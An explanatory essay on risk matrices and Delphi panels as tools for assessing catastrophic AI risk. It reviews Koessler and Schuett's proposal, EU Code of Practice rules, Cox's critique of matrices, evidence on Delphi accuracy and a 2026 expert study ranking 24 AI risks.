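# Risk Matrices and the Delphi Method in AI Risk Assessment, and the Criticisms of Both

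## How the two tools work, and the proposal that AI companies use them

A risk matrix is a table for ranking risks. One axis gives likelihood, the chance that a harm occurs within a stated period, and the other gives severity, how bad the harm would be. Each cell has a priority, usually shown as a colour, which is why some people call the table a heat map. The Delphi method collects expert judgment where data are lacking. Experts answer the same questions anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Both tools date from the Cold War and have spread far beyond the military.

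In 2023 two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy research institute, urged the companies building the most advanced AI to use both risk matrices and the Delphi method. Their paper, *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023), is addressed to OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and any other company whose stated goal is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that does as well as people or better at a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They focused on catastrophic risk, loosely the risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. No AI catastrophe on that scale has happened, so there are no accident statistics, and a company that wants to rank these risks has to rely on judgment.

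### How a risk matrix works

An organisation starts by writing two scales, one for likelihood and one for severity, usually with three to five steps each. The steps may be words, such as "remote" or "frequent", or ranges of numbers. *Safety Risk Matrices*, the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance on military equipment, contains examples of both. A likelihood step can be "likely to occur once per year on one site" or a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 per year. A severity step can be a single death, or one to ten "fatalities and weighted injuries", where an injury counts as a fraction of a death.

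Next the organisation decides what each combination means. A cell may hold a word (low, moderate, high), a score, a class from A to D, or an expected loss such as £45,000 a year. The colours stand for decisions. Green might mean that nobody needs to act, amber that someone must propose a remedy within the year, and red that work stops until the risk comes down.

Suppose a household rates its risks over the next twelve months. It calls a likelihood under 1% unlikely, 1% to 10% possible, and anything higher likely. It calls a loss under £500 minor, £500 to £10,000 moderate, and anything higher major. The family faces a 20% chance that someone steals its £400 bicycle and a 0.2% chance of a kitchen fire that would cost £50,000.

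| | Minor | Moderate | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Likely** | Amber: bicycle theft | Red | Red |
| **Possible** | Green | Amber | Red |
| **Unlikely** | Green | Green | Amber: kitchen fire |

The matrix rates both risks amber. This rating stands in for the quantitative risk, which is likelihood multiplied by severity. With the example's figures, this comes to 0.2 × £400, or £80, for the bicycle and 0.002 × £50,000, or £100, for the fire. The two amounts are close, so giving both risks the same rating seems fair.

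Small choices in the set-up can change the result. Over ten years instead of one, the chance of at least one fire rises to about 2%, which moves the fire up a row and turns it red, although the stove is the same. A likelihood therefore means very little without a time period. Koessler and Schuett point out that the level of detail matters too. If the household lists theft from the street, the station and the shed as separate risks, each with a chance of about 7%, all three come out green. The colours also cannot be added together. They form an ordinal scale, whose steps have an order but no fixed size, so two green risks need not equal one amber risk. Koessler and Schuett treat this as a caution for users, but Tony Cox, a risk analyst, had gone much further in 2008 and questioned whether matrices rank risks properly at all.

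The risk matrix comes from American military engineering. The US Department of Defense first issued its system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882, in 1969. The 1984 revision included sample matrices that crossed four severity categories, from catastrophic to negligible, with five likelihood levels, from frequent to improbable. Matrices today still use much the same labels. Civilian industries also adopted the matrix, and the International Electrotechnical Commission describes it in IEC 31010, a catalogue of risk assessment techniques. Koessler and Schuett used the 2019 edition.

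### How a Delphi study works

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute that then worked mainly for the Air Force, developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s. In an early study, seven experts took the part of a Soviet planner and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a set amount. No experiment could settle that question, and the usual alternative was to have the experts debate it in person. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of RAND published an account of the study in 1963.

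Koessler and Schuett describe how organisations now use the Delphi method. The organisers write questions, often about the probability or extent of some event by a given date. One study in the 1970s, for example, estimated what share of cars would be electric within ten years. The organisers send the questions to a panel of anywhere from a handful to more than a hundred people. Each panellist answers alone and gives reasons. The organisers then circulate the answers, in full or as a summary, with the reasons but without the names. Panellists read them and may revise their own answers. The cycle repeats until the panel agrees or the answers stop changing, typically after two to four rounds.

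Suppose nine of ten panellists put the share of electric cars at 5% to 10%, and the tenth says 40%. In a meeting, the tenth might keep quiet, or might win the others over simply by being the most senior person there. In a Delphi study, the other nine see the 40% figure and the reasoning behind it, perhaps a fall in battery prices that they had not heard about. Some of them will revise their estimates if the reasoning is good. Because nobody knows who gave which answer, they can ignore weak reasoning without offending anybody, and the tenth can drop to 15% in the next round without admitting a mistake in public. The feedback shares what only one expert knew, and without it a second round would just repeat the first.

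The Delphi method leaves a good deal of power with the organisers, who choose the panel, word the questions and write the summary. Panellists may also stop changing their estimates without having agreed. If five people settle at 5% and five at 40%, the study ends with an average of 22.5%, which is nobody's estimate.

### Koessler and Schuett's case for both

Koessler and Schuett collected more than a hundred techniques from the catalogue in IEC 31010 and from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They dropped techniques that cover only a firm's own business risks, since an AI catastrophe would harm society as a whole. They also dropped those that neglect rare, extreme events, those that keep staff reliable at routine tasks, and many that engineers had devised for hardware failures. They favoured techniques that can handle interacting causes, bring together people with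 different expertise and give insight into future developments. They chose ten and gave three of them the highest grade, "strongly recommended": the Delphi method, risk matrices, and typologies and taxonomies, which are structured lists of what could go wrong.

Koessler and Schuett gave the Delphi method its grade because it pools different viewpoints, looks ahead, can produce numbers and lets people take part remotely. They add that its near-term forecasts are usually more accurate than both the average of separate opinions and an unstructured discussion, citing a 1999 review by Rowe and Wright. In discussing causal mapping, another technique on their list, they suggest that anonymous participation could make it easier for experts from rival AI companies to work together. The same should be true of a Delphi panel.

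A risk matrix is easy to use and read, and it puts different kinds of risk on one page. Koessler and Schuett want catastrophic risks on the same chart as a company's financial, reputational and intellectual-property risks, so that executives and auditors can weigh them together. This is probably the best argument for the tool, because executives will rank lawsuits and lost revenue with or without a matrix, and they are unlikely to give much money or attention to a danger that is missing from the ranking.

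ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, divides risk assessment into three steps, which are identifying risks, analysing them, and evaluating whether they are acceptable. The Delphi method is used in the second step and the matrix in the third. For example, a Delphi panel might estimate a 4% chance that users will get round a model's safeguards against weapons advice within a year of release. The company uses that estimate to find the row of the matrix and its own severity scale to find the column. The rule for that cell then determines whether it releases the model.

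In this arrangement the panel rates only one axis of the matrix. Koessler and Schuett note that severity ratings for the worst outcomes will probably depend on fundamental ethical questions. A trillion deaths may clearly be worse than 100 million, but either is very hard to compare with lasting environmental damage or with the erosion of public knowledge by misinformation. They also warn that the likelihoods may be "highly speculative".

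Under the proposal, a company could show a panel its plan before training or fine-tuning a model, including the architecture, dataset and amount of computing power, along with what it knows about dangerous capabilities in similar models. The panel would forecast which dangerous capabilities and tendencies the new model may develop, early enough for the company to change the plan or prepare safeguards. Before a release, a panel could estimate how the rest of the industry will react, including how likely competitors are to release similar models or attract more investment, and how likely new companies are to appear. It could also estimate how much a delay of a given length would lower each of those probabilities.

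This second use has a partial precedent. Before launching GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI consulted professional forecasters, who predicted among other things that a later launch would reduce competitive dynamics. Koessler and Schuett say a Delphi study could have supplied probabilities for specific risks in this situation. The episode is evidence that a leading company will seek outside forecasts before a release, but not that the Delphi method works for this purpose.

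The obstacles to using the Delphi method are mostly practical. Outside experts often need confidential information to forecast well, and a company may not trust them with its most sensitive secrets, even under a non-disclosure agreement. A study can also take from a couple of days to several months. Koessler and Schuett would reserve the method for especially important decisions, above all whether to deploy a model, and would bring in external forecasters with strong track records.

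Their selection is weakest in how it filters for rare, extreme events. They kept only techniques that can account for such events, but they included the matrix with little argument that it can, beyond suggesting some changes to its axes and priorities. They generally preferred qualitative techniques because the likelihood of an unprecedented catastrophe is so hard to quantify, but they thought companies should at least try to quantify it, since numbers make concerns concrete and easier to compare.

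They write that the ten techniques "will not be sufficient to assess catastrophic risks from AI", and that companies should use several at once and also test their models directly for dangerous capabilities and propensities. They concede that much of the paper will be obvious to risk managers in other industries, but argue that AI companies should still take these basic steps.

### What rules and standards now ask for

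Rating likelihood and severity has since become part of European regulation. The EU's AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety part, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commit to estimating the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk they identify. They may express the estimate as a "risk score, risk matrix, probability distribution", or in another adequate format, in words or in numbers. One sample matrix entry pairs "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high", and another pairs a percentage range with a range of damage in euros.

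The estimate is supposed to rest on evidence. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies test the model, work out how particular scenarios might unfold after release and monitor the model in use, and the results inform the rating. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the modelling and estimation of risk as a major advance on companies' earlier practice.

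The chapter's list of ways to gather information includes expert panels and forecasts of general trends but does not mention the Delphi method by name. Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they can draw on forecasts made jointly with other providers. In March 2026, a taskforce of signatories considered combining the companies' separate estimates into one industry view, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. This would be a Delphi study only if the companies also exchanged their reasons anonymously and then revised their estimates.

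It is less clear how much a matrix affects the final decision. Under the European Commission's text, signatories judge whether a risk is acceptable mainly by using tiers that they define by what a model can do. A tier's definition may include risk estimates but doesn't have to. The companies must still take their risk analysis into account, allow a safety margin and justify the decision in a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI. Even so, a company could fill in a matrix for every risk and base its decision mainly on a capability threshold.

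The AI Office can now enforce these commitments. It gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Code had 29 signatories in February 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to the newsletter issue *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had not signed.

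Companies still choose most of the scales and cut-offs themselves. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* describes biological risk evaluations that are difficult to compare across providers because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, complains more broadly that providers' own criteria still partly determine what compliance and safety mean. In a risk matrix, one company's "unlikely" may therefore be another's "possible", and an amber rating from each may represent different levels of risk.

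International standards have so far done little to close that gap. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety in general, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, much as the AI Act does. But Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that standards bodies developed most AI-specific risk standards for narrow systems, before today's general-purpose models existed.

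CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026), also known as prEN 18228, went out to national standards bodies in May 2026. The German consultation on it closed on 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). Under the draft, providers of AI systems would identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, and control them. It applies to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*. Providers would have to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft specifies no acceptable levels, according to DIN's summary, so each provider would still decide where the boundary between amber and red lies.

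## The case against risk matrices: Tony Cox's 2008 paper and the replies

By 2008 organisations were using risk matrices for terrorism, climate change and highway construction projects, and national and international standards encouraged their use. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) observed that there was little research on whether matrices improve decisions. Cox compared matrix ratings with the quantitative risks behind them and argued that matrices have poor resolution, rank some risks wrongly, misdirect resources, and have ambiguous inputs and outputs.

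### The four charges

A risk matrix sorts every possible risk into a handful of colours, so very different risks end up with the same one. Cox calls this range compression, and says that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. The compression is often worst in the top band because it has no upper limit. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), which summarises a study by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel, describes an oil-industry matrix whose highest severity band starts at $20 million. A $20 million loss gets the same score there as a $50 billion one, which is about the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo blowout. Raters add to the compression by giving most of their answers in one part of the scale. Douglas Hubbard, a prominent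 critic of scoring methods, found that 75% of answers on a five-point scale are a 3 or a 4, according to *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a post on the management blog Eight to Late.

A ranking error is worse than a tie because it directs attention to the smaller risk. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells an example of Cox's based on the American military standard. One fault spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the top likelihood category, so the severity of a single spill determines the rating, which is medium for the small spill and high for the large one. Yet the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, compared with ten pounds from the large one. The household matrix in the previous section has a similar fault. It puts a 0.9% chance of losing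 £9,000 in green and an 11% chance of losing £600 in red, although the expected losses are £81 and £66 respectively.

Even a correct ranking would be a poor guide to spending, because it leaves out each remedy's cost and effect. Suppose the household can afford either a bicycle lock or a kitchen extinguisher, each at £30. The lock would cut the chance of theft from 20% to 5%, saving £60 a year on average, and would turn the bicycle's rating green. The extinguisher would cut the chance of a £50,000 fire from 0.2% to 0.02%, saving £90 a year on average, but the fire's rating would stay amber because it is already in the lowest row. Anyone trying to reduce the number of amber ratings would therefore buy the lock, even though the extinguisher would save more.

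Severity ratings in a risk matrix can be ambiguous. An earthquake may crack some plaster or destroy a district, and the matrix doesn't specify which severity column to put it in. One analyst might use the average outcome and another the worst plausible one, and Cox warns that different users may give opposite ratings to the same quantitative risk. Likelihood can be just as ambiguous. In ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, engineers may rate exposure to a hazard either by how often it arises or by how much of the driving time it takes up, and Krisper notes that switching between the two can change the score entirely. In a borderline case, dropping one safety class can halve the cost of developing a component.

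### When the severe risks are the rare ones

Cox's harshest phrase, "worse than useless", applies to risks whose likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe risks tend to be less likely. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) expect this pattern in many, if not most, situations where people use matrices, because organisations have already worked to make the worst accidents rare.

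The demonstration needs only two rows and two columns. Let both scales run from 0 to 1, with a cut at 0.5. The matrix rates a risk low if it falls below the cut on both scales, high if it falls above on both, and medium otherwise. Now suppose that every risk obeys the rule

likelihood = 0.75 − severity.

A risk with severity 0.7 and likelihood 0.05 has a quantitative risk of 0.035, and the matrix rates it medium. A risk with severity 0.4 and likelihood 0.35 has a quantitative risk of 0.14, four times as large, but the matrix rates it low.

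The same reversal happens all along the line, with every medium risk smaller than every low one. Quantitative risk here is severity × (0.75 − severity), which rises from zero to a peak of about 0.141 at severity 0.375 and then falls back to zero. It is above 0.125 for the low ratings, which cover severities between 0.25 and 0.5, and at most 0.125 for the medium ratings, which cover the two ends of the line.

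The matrix wrongly ranks every pair of one medium and one low risk, half of which a coin toss would rank correctly. When two risks have the same rating, the user has to toss a coin. If the risks lie evenly along the line, medium-low pairs make up four-ninths of all pairs, so someone who follows the matrix will rank only about 28% of all pairs correctly.

A perfect straight line is an extreme case, and real risks scatter around any trend. Likelihood and severity can also be positively correlated. If they were always equal, every risk rated low would have a quantitative risk below 0.25 and every risk rated high would have one above it, so the colours would never put a smaller risk above a larger one. But the matrix would then add little, because people can easily see that a risk which is both likelier and more severe should come first.

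Koessler and Schuett's cautions about matrices concern value judgments, level of detail and adding up ratings, and they overlap with Cox's criticism that matrices are ambiguous. Koessler and Schuett do not list range compression, ranking errors, negative correlation or the misallocation of resources. These omissions may come from the standards literature, since an ISO list of limitations quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues also covers subjective ratings and adding up risks, but not the danger of ranking risks in the wrong order.

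### What a consistent matrix has to look like

Cox also proposed three conditions, or axioms, that any sensible matrix should meet. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains them and sketches the proofs.

*Weak consistency* requires every risk in a red cell to be larger than every risk in a green cell. *Betweenness* requires an intermediate colour between green and red, so that a small rise in likelihood and severity can't take a risk straight from one to the other. No two-by-two matrix can satisfy both conditions. *Consistent colouring* would ideally give equal risks the same colour, but this is impossible on a grid because cell borders are horizontal or vertical, while points of equal risk lie on a curve. The curve for a quantitative risk of 0.2, for instance, slopes down from likelihood 1 and severity 0.2 to likelihood 0.2 and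 severity 1, cutting through the middle of cells. Cox therefore applies the condition only to red and green, and uses amber for cells that mix larger and smaller risks.

Cox proved from these conditions that every cell in the left column and the bottom row must be green, and that no cell in the second column from the left or the second row from the bottom can be red. With three colours and three equal steps on each scale, only one colouring meets the conditions. The table gives the range of quantitative risk in each cell.

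| Likelihood | Severity 0 to ⅓ | Severity ⅓ to ⅔ | Severity ⅔ to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **⅔ to 1** | Green: 0 to 0.33 | Amber: 0.22 to 0.67 | Red: 0.44 to 1 |
| **⅓ to ⅔** | Green: 0 to 0.22 | Amber: 0.11 to 0.44 | Amber: 0.22 to 0.67 |
| **0 to ⅓** | Green: 0 to 0.11 | Green: 0 to 0.22 | Green: 0 to 0.33 |

The bottom right cell shows why the rule holds. It cannot be red, because it contains risks close to zero, smaller than many in the green cell at bottom left. It cannot be amber either, because its largest risk is 0.33 and the smallest risk in the red cell is 0.44.

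Even this matrix ranks some risks in the wrong order. A risk with likelihood and severity both at 0.35 is rated amber, although their product is 0.12, while a risk with likelihood 0.3 and severity 0.95 is rated green, although the product is 0.29. The colours guarantee the right order only when one risk is red and the other is green. If risks are spread evenly across the grid, about 12% of random pairs meet that condition.

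The theorem assumes that risk is likelihood multiplied by severity and that both scales start at zero. The second assumption often fails in practice because many organisations use logarithmic scales, on which each step is a fixed multiple of the one before. Suppose the lowest likelihood band runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 a year, and each severity band covers ten times as many deaths as the last. In the bottom row, an accident that kills 1 to 10 people has a quantitative risk of at most 0.001 deaths a year. One that kills 10,000 to 100,000 has a risk of at least 0.1, so its cell can be amber or red without contradiction.

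Logarithmic scales also limit how badly rounding can misorder risks. If every band on both axes spans a factor of ten, each cell covers a hundredfold range of risk, and all the cells along a falling diagonal cover the same range. Neighbouring diagonals overlap by a factor of ten. If each diagonal has its own priority, the matrix can still put a smaller risk above a larger one, but only if the larger is at most ten times the smaller. This limit no longer holds if users also put everything below 1 in 100,000 into the bottom row. The row then reaches down to zero and the theorem applies again, which matters for AI catastrophes that people consider very unlikely.

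### How matrices perform in practice

Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's theory on 12 infections that patients can catch from blood transfusions, from HIV to syphilis. They used Canadian prevalence figures from 1987 to 1996 and rated severity by criteria from the UK's National Health Service. The correlation between likelihood and severity was −0.81, and Cox had warned about such negative correlations. Range compression was clear, since risks in the green (low) category spanned a factor of 1,000, from 0.003 to 3. However, the matrix made no ranking errors. It rated two common viruses, with quantitative risks of 40 and 90, as medium and the other ten infections as low.

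The researchers found an error only after they fitted a curve to the data and generated four extra points in a gap where there were no real infections. The matrix rated two of these points medium, though their risks of 0.21 and 0.5 were lower than the risk of 3 for a real virus it rated low. This confirms that errors can happen with realistic numbers, but it is little evidence of how often they do. The real data included only two medium risks and no high ones, so there were few chances for an error to appear. The quantitative risks used as the benchmark also depend on judgment. HIV has a risk of 0.1 and Epstein-Barr virus 90 because the researchers set the severity of HIV at only a thousand times that of Epstein-Barr.

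To see how professionals build matrices, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel selected 30 oil and gas papers that promoted matrices as best practice and showed one in use. According to JPT, most of the matrices had inconsistent colours, with some red cells less risky than some amber ones. Five of the papers gave the worst risks the lowest scores, and the rest gave them the highest. This choice can change the ranking when users multiply likelihood by severity. On a rising five-point scale, a risk with likelihood 5 and severity 1 scores 5, and one with likelihood 3 and severity 2 scores 6, so the second risk ranks as worse. If the scale is reversed, the scores become 1 × 5 = 5 and 3 × 4 = 12, and the first risk ranks as worse because low scores are now the bad ones. Small changes in the width of the bands could also change the ranking. The three researchers found no published scientific study showing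 that matrices improve risk management decisions.

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. Participants saw one or two flood risks, either on a matrix or in a short text, and answered 18 questions that required them to compare risks on logarithmic scales. In the first experiment, participants who saw the standard matrix scored 7.60 and those who read the text scored 7.21, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those who saw a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the severe and likely corner scored 7.75, slightly better than those who read the text.

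In the second experiment, half of the participants saw the steps labelled 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and half saw 1, 5, 25, 125, 625, which reflects the fivefold jump between steps. The average score was 7.61 with the first set of labels and 10.39 with the second. Much of the gain seems to come from the numbers rather than the grid, because people who read the text with the new labels and a separate key scored 10.91, slightly above those who saw a matrix with the same labels and key. Sutherland and colleagues measured comprehension among mostly inexperienced users, so the results don't show whether risk managers decide better with a matrix. The results suggest that ordinary labels lead readers to underestimate how far apart two cells are.

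### The defence

Cox's 2008 paper concludes that risk matrices should be "used with caution, and only with careful explanations of ..." Talbot, a risk practitioner who defends matrices, stresses this line against readers who treat the paper as a condemnation of matrices, and adds that critics tend to pick badly designed examples. But bad design cannot be the whole explanation for the flaws critics find, because one of Talbot's own illustrations has similar problems. Five risks that all rate medium have expected losses from $9,000 to $10 million, while another with an expected loss of $90,000 rates high.

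The better defence of risk matrices is that they help people discuss risk. Talbot (2018) argues that a matrix keeps a workshop on track and provokes robust discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating. Vatanpour and colleagues agree that building one can get staff talking about what might go wrong and how well they have prepared. They would keep the tool, provided that its results inform decisions rather than drive them. This is plausible, but it supports a smaller role than many organisations give the matrix. The UK Ministry of Defence, for example, presents it as a screening tool that can help users decide which issues "need not be considered further at this time". Ranking errors do the most harm at that stage, because nobody may look again at a larger risk that was wrongly screened out.

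Some of the faults can be repaired. In *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025), Taggart and Wilke of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology built a matrix for weather warnings that uses probability forecasts. They begin with a flaw in matrices that treat moderate, severe and extreme weather as separate outcomes. If a warning requires at least a 10% chance in a single category, a forecast of 9% for each of the three produces no warning, although the chance of at least moderate weather is 27%. A forecast of 11% for moderate weather and 0% for anything worse does produce a warning.

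Taggart and Wilke's remedy is to make the categories overlap. For heavy rain in Sydney, the forecaster gives the probability of more than 100 mm, more than 150 mm and more than 200 mm, marks one cell for each, and issues the highest warning level among the three. They also require the left column and bottom row to carry no warning, as in Cox's theorem, but their reason is practical. If the lowest likelihood band includes 0%, any warning level in that row would always be in force.

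The cut-offs depend on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If missing a flood is four times as bad as a false alarm, a warning is worthwhile once the probability passes 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Taggart and Wilke then score each forecast against what happened, with 0.8 penalty points for a miss and 0.2 for a false alarm. Forecasters get the best expected score by giving honest ratings. This answers much of Cox's criticism about ambiguity and makes the embedded judgments explicit. But so far the evidence consists of simulated forecasters and a case study of one cyclone. The scoring also works only where events are common enough to check many forecasts against outcomes.

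### Numbers instead of colours

Hubbard and Krisper want organisations to drop matrices and quantify risks in full. In Krisper's procedure, experts give a range or a probability distribution for each factor instead of choosing a category. A computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing values from these ranges thousands of times and adding up the losses in each run. The result is a curve showing the chance of losing more than any given amount, which managers compare with the losses they are prepared to tolerate. The household would see that it has about a 20% chance of losing at least £400 in a year and a 0.2% chance of losing £50,000. It might accept the first risk and insure against the second, even though multiplying likelihood by severity gives almost the same result for both.

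*The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) develops that last point. Wall, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, argues that risk depends on how the decision maker feels about the possible outcomes as well as on their likelihood and size. In Wall's example, a simulation combines geological data on earthquakes with engineers' and insurers' damage models to forecast costs over 20 years. Given the same forecast, someone who regards any cost above 20 units as a loss finds the risk significant, while someone whose threshold is about 28 does not. A matrix with colours chosen by someone else cannot capture this difference. Wall would also have experts help build such models instead of rating likelihood and severity directly, since people are unreliable at judging either.

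The earthquake example also shows that full quantification needs data, in this case records of past earthquakes and of what insurers paid for the damage. Krisper concedes that overlooking an important factor spoils a quantitative model just as it spoils a matrix, and a simulation that starts from biased guesses will produce biased results. Vatanpour and colleagues say they have no viable alternative for risks where nobody has prior knowledge of likelihood and severity. When an estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, that error may matter more than the rounding in a well-made logarithmic matrix.

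Lack of data is still a weak reason to record only a colour. If experts think a probability lies somewhere between 0.01% and 10%, they normally have to choose one row of the matrix, and the next reader cannot tell that they were unsure, as a written range would show. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge that numbers can make a rough guess look precise, but they consider vague words the greater danger because intelligence analysts have taken "serious possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%.

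## Delphi studies of AI risk: what they found and how far to trust them

Most of the evidence that Delphi panels are accurate comes from much easier questions than whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Rowe and Wright's 1999 review, which Koessler and Schuett cite, judged the method favourably for near-term forecasts and for quantities with known values, where researchers could check the answers. Rowe and Wright added that accuracy may depend heavily on how much detail panellists exchange between rounds, how well they know the subject and how good they are at forecasting.

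### The record on longer forecasts

Few people have checked a Delphi forecast decades later. In 2011, Parente and Anderson-Parente checked a 30-year forecast about the American mental health profession. The panel had correctly judged whether 14 of 18 developments would happen, and its timing for those 14 was accurate to within about one to five years. Finley and Parente (2019), in *A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy*, checked forecasts about a field that helps people regain mental skills after a brain injury. In 1987, 50 licensed professionals had made forecasts about 31 developments. They were right about whether a development would happen roughly 80% of the time, and their dates were also accurate to within one to five years.

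These scores are less impressive than they look. If 25 of the 31 developments happened, someone who answered yes every time would also have scored 81%. Finley and Parente found that the professionals did lean towards yes, with a significant bias towards predicting things that never happened. Parente had also run the original poll. Members of a profession know its plans and help carry them out, an advantage that a panel on AI catastrophes doesn't have.

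Other checks of Delphi forecasts have had mixed results. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) went back to the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast and found that the forecasts had been over-optimistic and that many contributors had lost faith in the project. *Delphi method applicability in drug foresight* reports that a Finnish panel correctly expected public approval of drug use to rise and enforcement to become more lenient by 2020. But approval rose slowly, and the marked increase in new synthetic drugs that the panel expected did not happen. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) looked beyond the Delphi method and found that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, while quantitative methods are best at predicting when. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies,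 but the data did not explain why.

RAND's early forecasts about automation should be a good test, as they are now more than 60 years old. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) gives the results of a Delphi exercise with 82 experts on topics ranging from artificial intelligence to weather control. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020) lists automatic translation and the loss of some jobs to robots among RAND's hits, and a device for lifting enemy troops off the ground by controlling gravity among its misses. But Bauman gives no dates for the automation forecasts and no number of jobs, and almost any forecast of automation would count as a hit if robots only had to eliminate "some jobs". To score the forecasts properly, we would need to compare the date and scale the panel predicted with employment records. The panel's population forecast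 can be checked this way because it included a number and a date. The panel expected 8 billion people by 2100, but the world already had 7.8 billion in 2020, so the forecast was about 80 years out.

*Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), a critique that RAND itself published, examined about 150 studies. It argued that organisers asked vague questions, chose "experts" unsystematically, accepted snap judgments on complex issues, and produced agreement by group suggestion. In many cases, experts and laypeople gave indistinguishable answers. Sackman advised governments and companies to drop the conventional Delphi method until experiments had established that it worked, though he conceded that he had not proved most of its results wrong. Rowe and Wright's review answers part of this criticism because it draws on questions with checkable answers. It does not answer Sackman's objection to forecasts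 that nobody can check against an outside measure, which still include estimates of AI catastrophe.

### A Delphi study of 24 AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed Delphi study of AI risk so far. It involved 272 experts from 37 countries. To qualify, an expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Nearly half of those who named an employer worked at universities, and nine worked at frontier AI companies. The experts gave their first answers in September 2025 and could revise them in October and again in November. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds.

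The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI that pursues its own goals. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so far fewer than 272 people rated each one, from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five severity levels (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. An expert might put 10 points on negligible, 20 on minor, 35 on substantial, 25 on severe and 10 on catastrophic. The spread of points shows how unsure the expert is, which a single cell of a risk matrix does not.

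A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy. The experts considered two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments add no new safeguards specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left those efforts vague, so experts may have had different policies in mind.

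The table shows the average probability of a catastrophic outcome for the five risks with the highest average severity. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
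| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks averaged at least 10%. With mitigations, all 24 were still at 5% or more, and five stayed above 10%: the top three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). The figure for AI that pursues its own goals fell from about 17% to 9%. The experts' comments suggest why some risks stayed high despite mitigations. One argued that dangerous capabilities are hard to predict because they emerge as developers make systems larger. Another thought power centralisation would persist because the companies that build AI are also best placed to profit from it.

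The panel agreed more about who should act. It gave most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. It rated users and the general public as the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus only if at least 90% of experts were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and most chose the median itself. Ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" met this test 81% of the time, compared with 14% for those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". They did not apply a consensus test to the probabilities of catastrophe.

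All the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, and their answers varied widely. Only 26.8% of the panel chose the top risk, weapons and cyberattacks. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by this measure but twentieth by average severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been weighing concerns that the severity scale doesn't fully capture.

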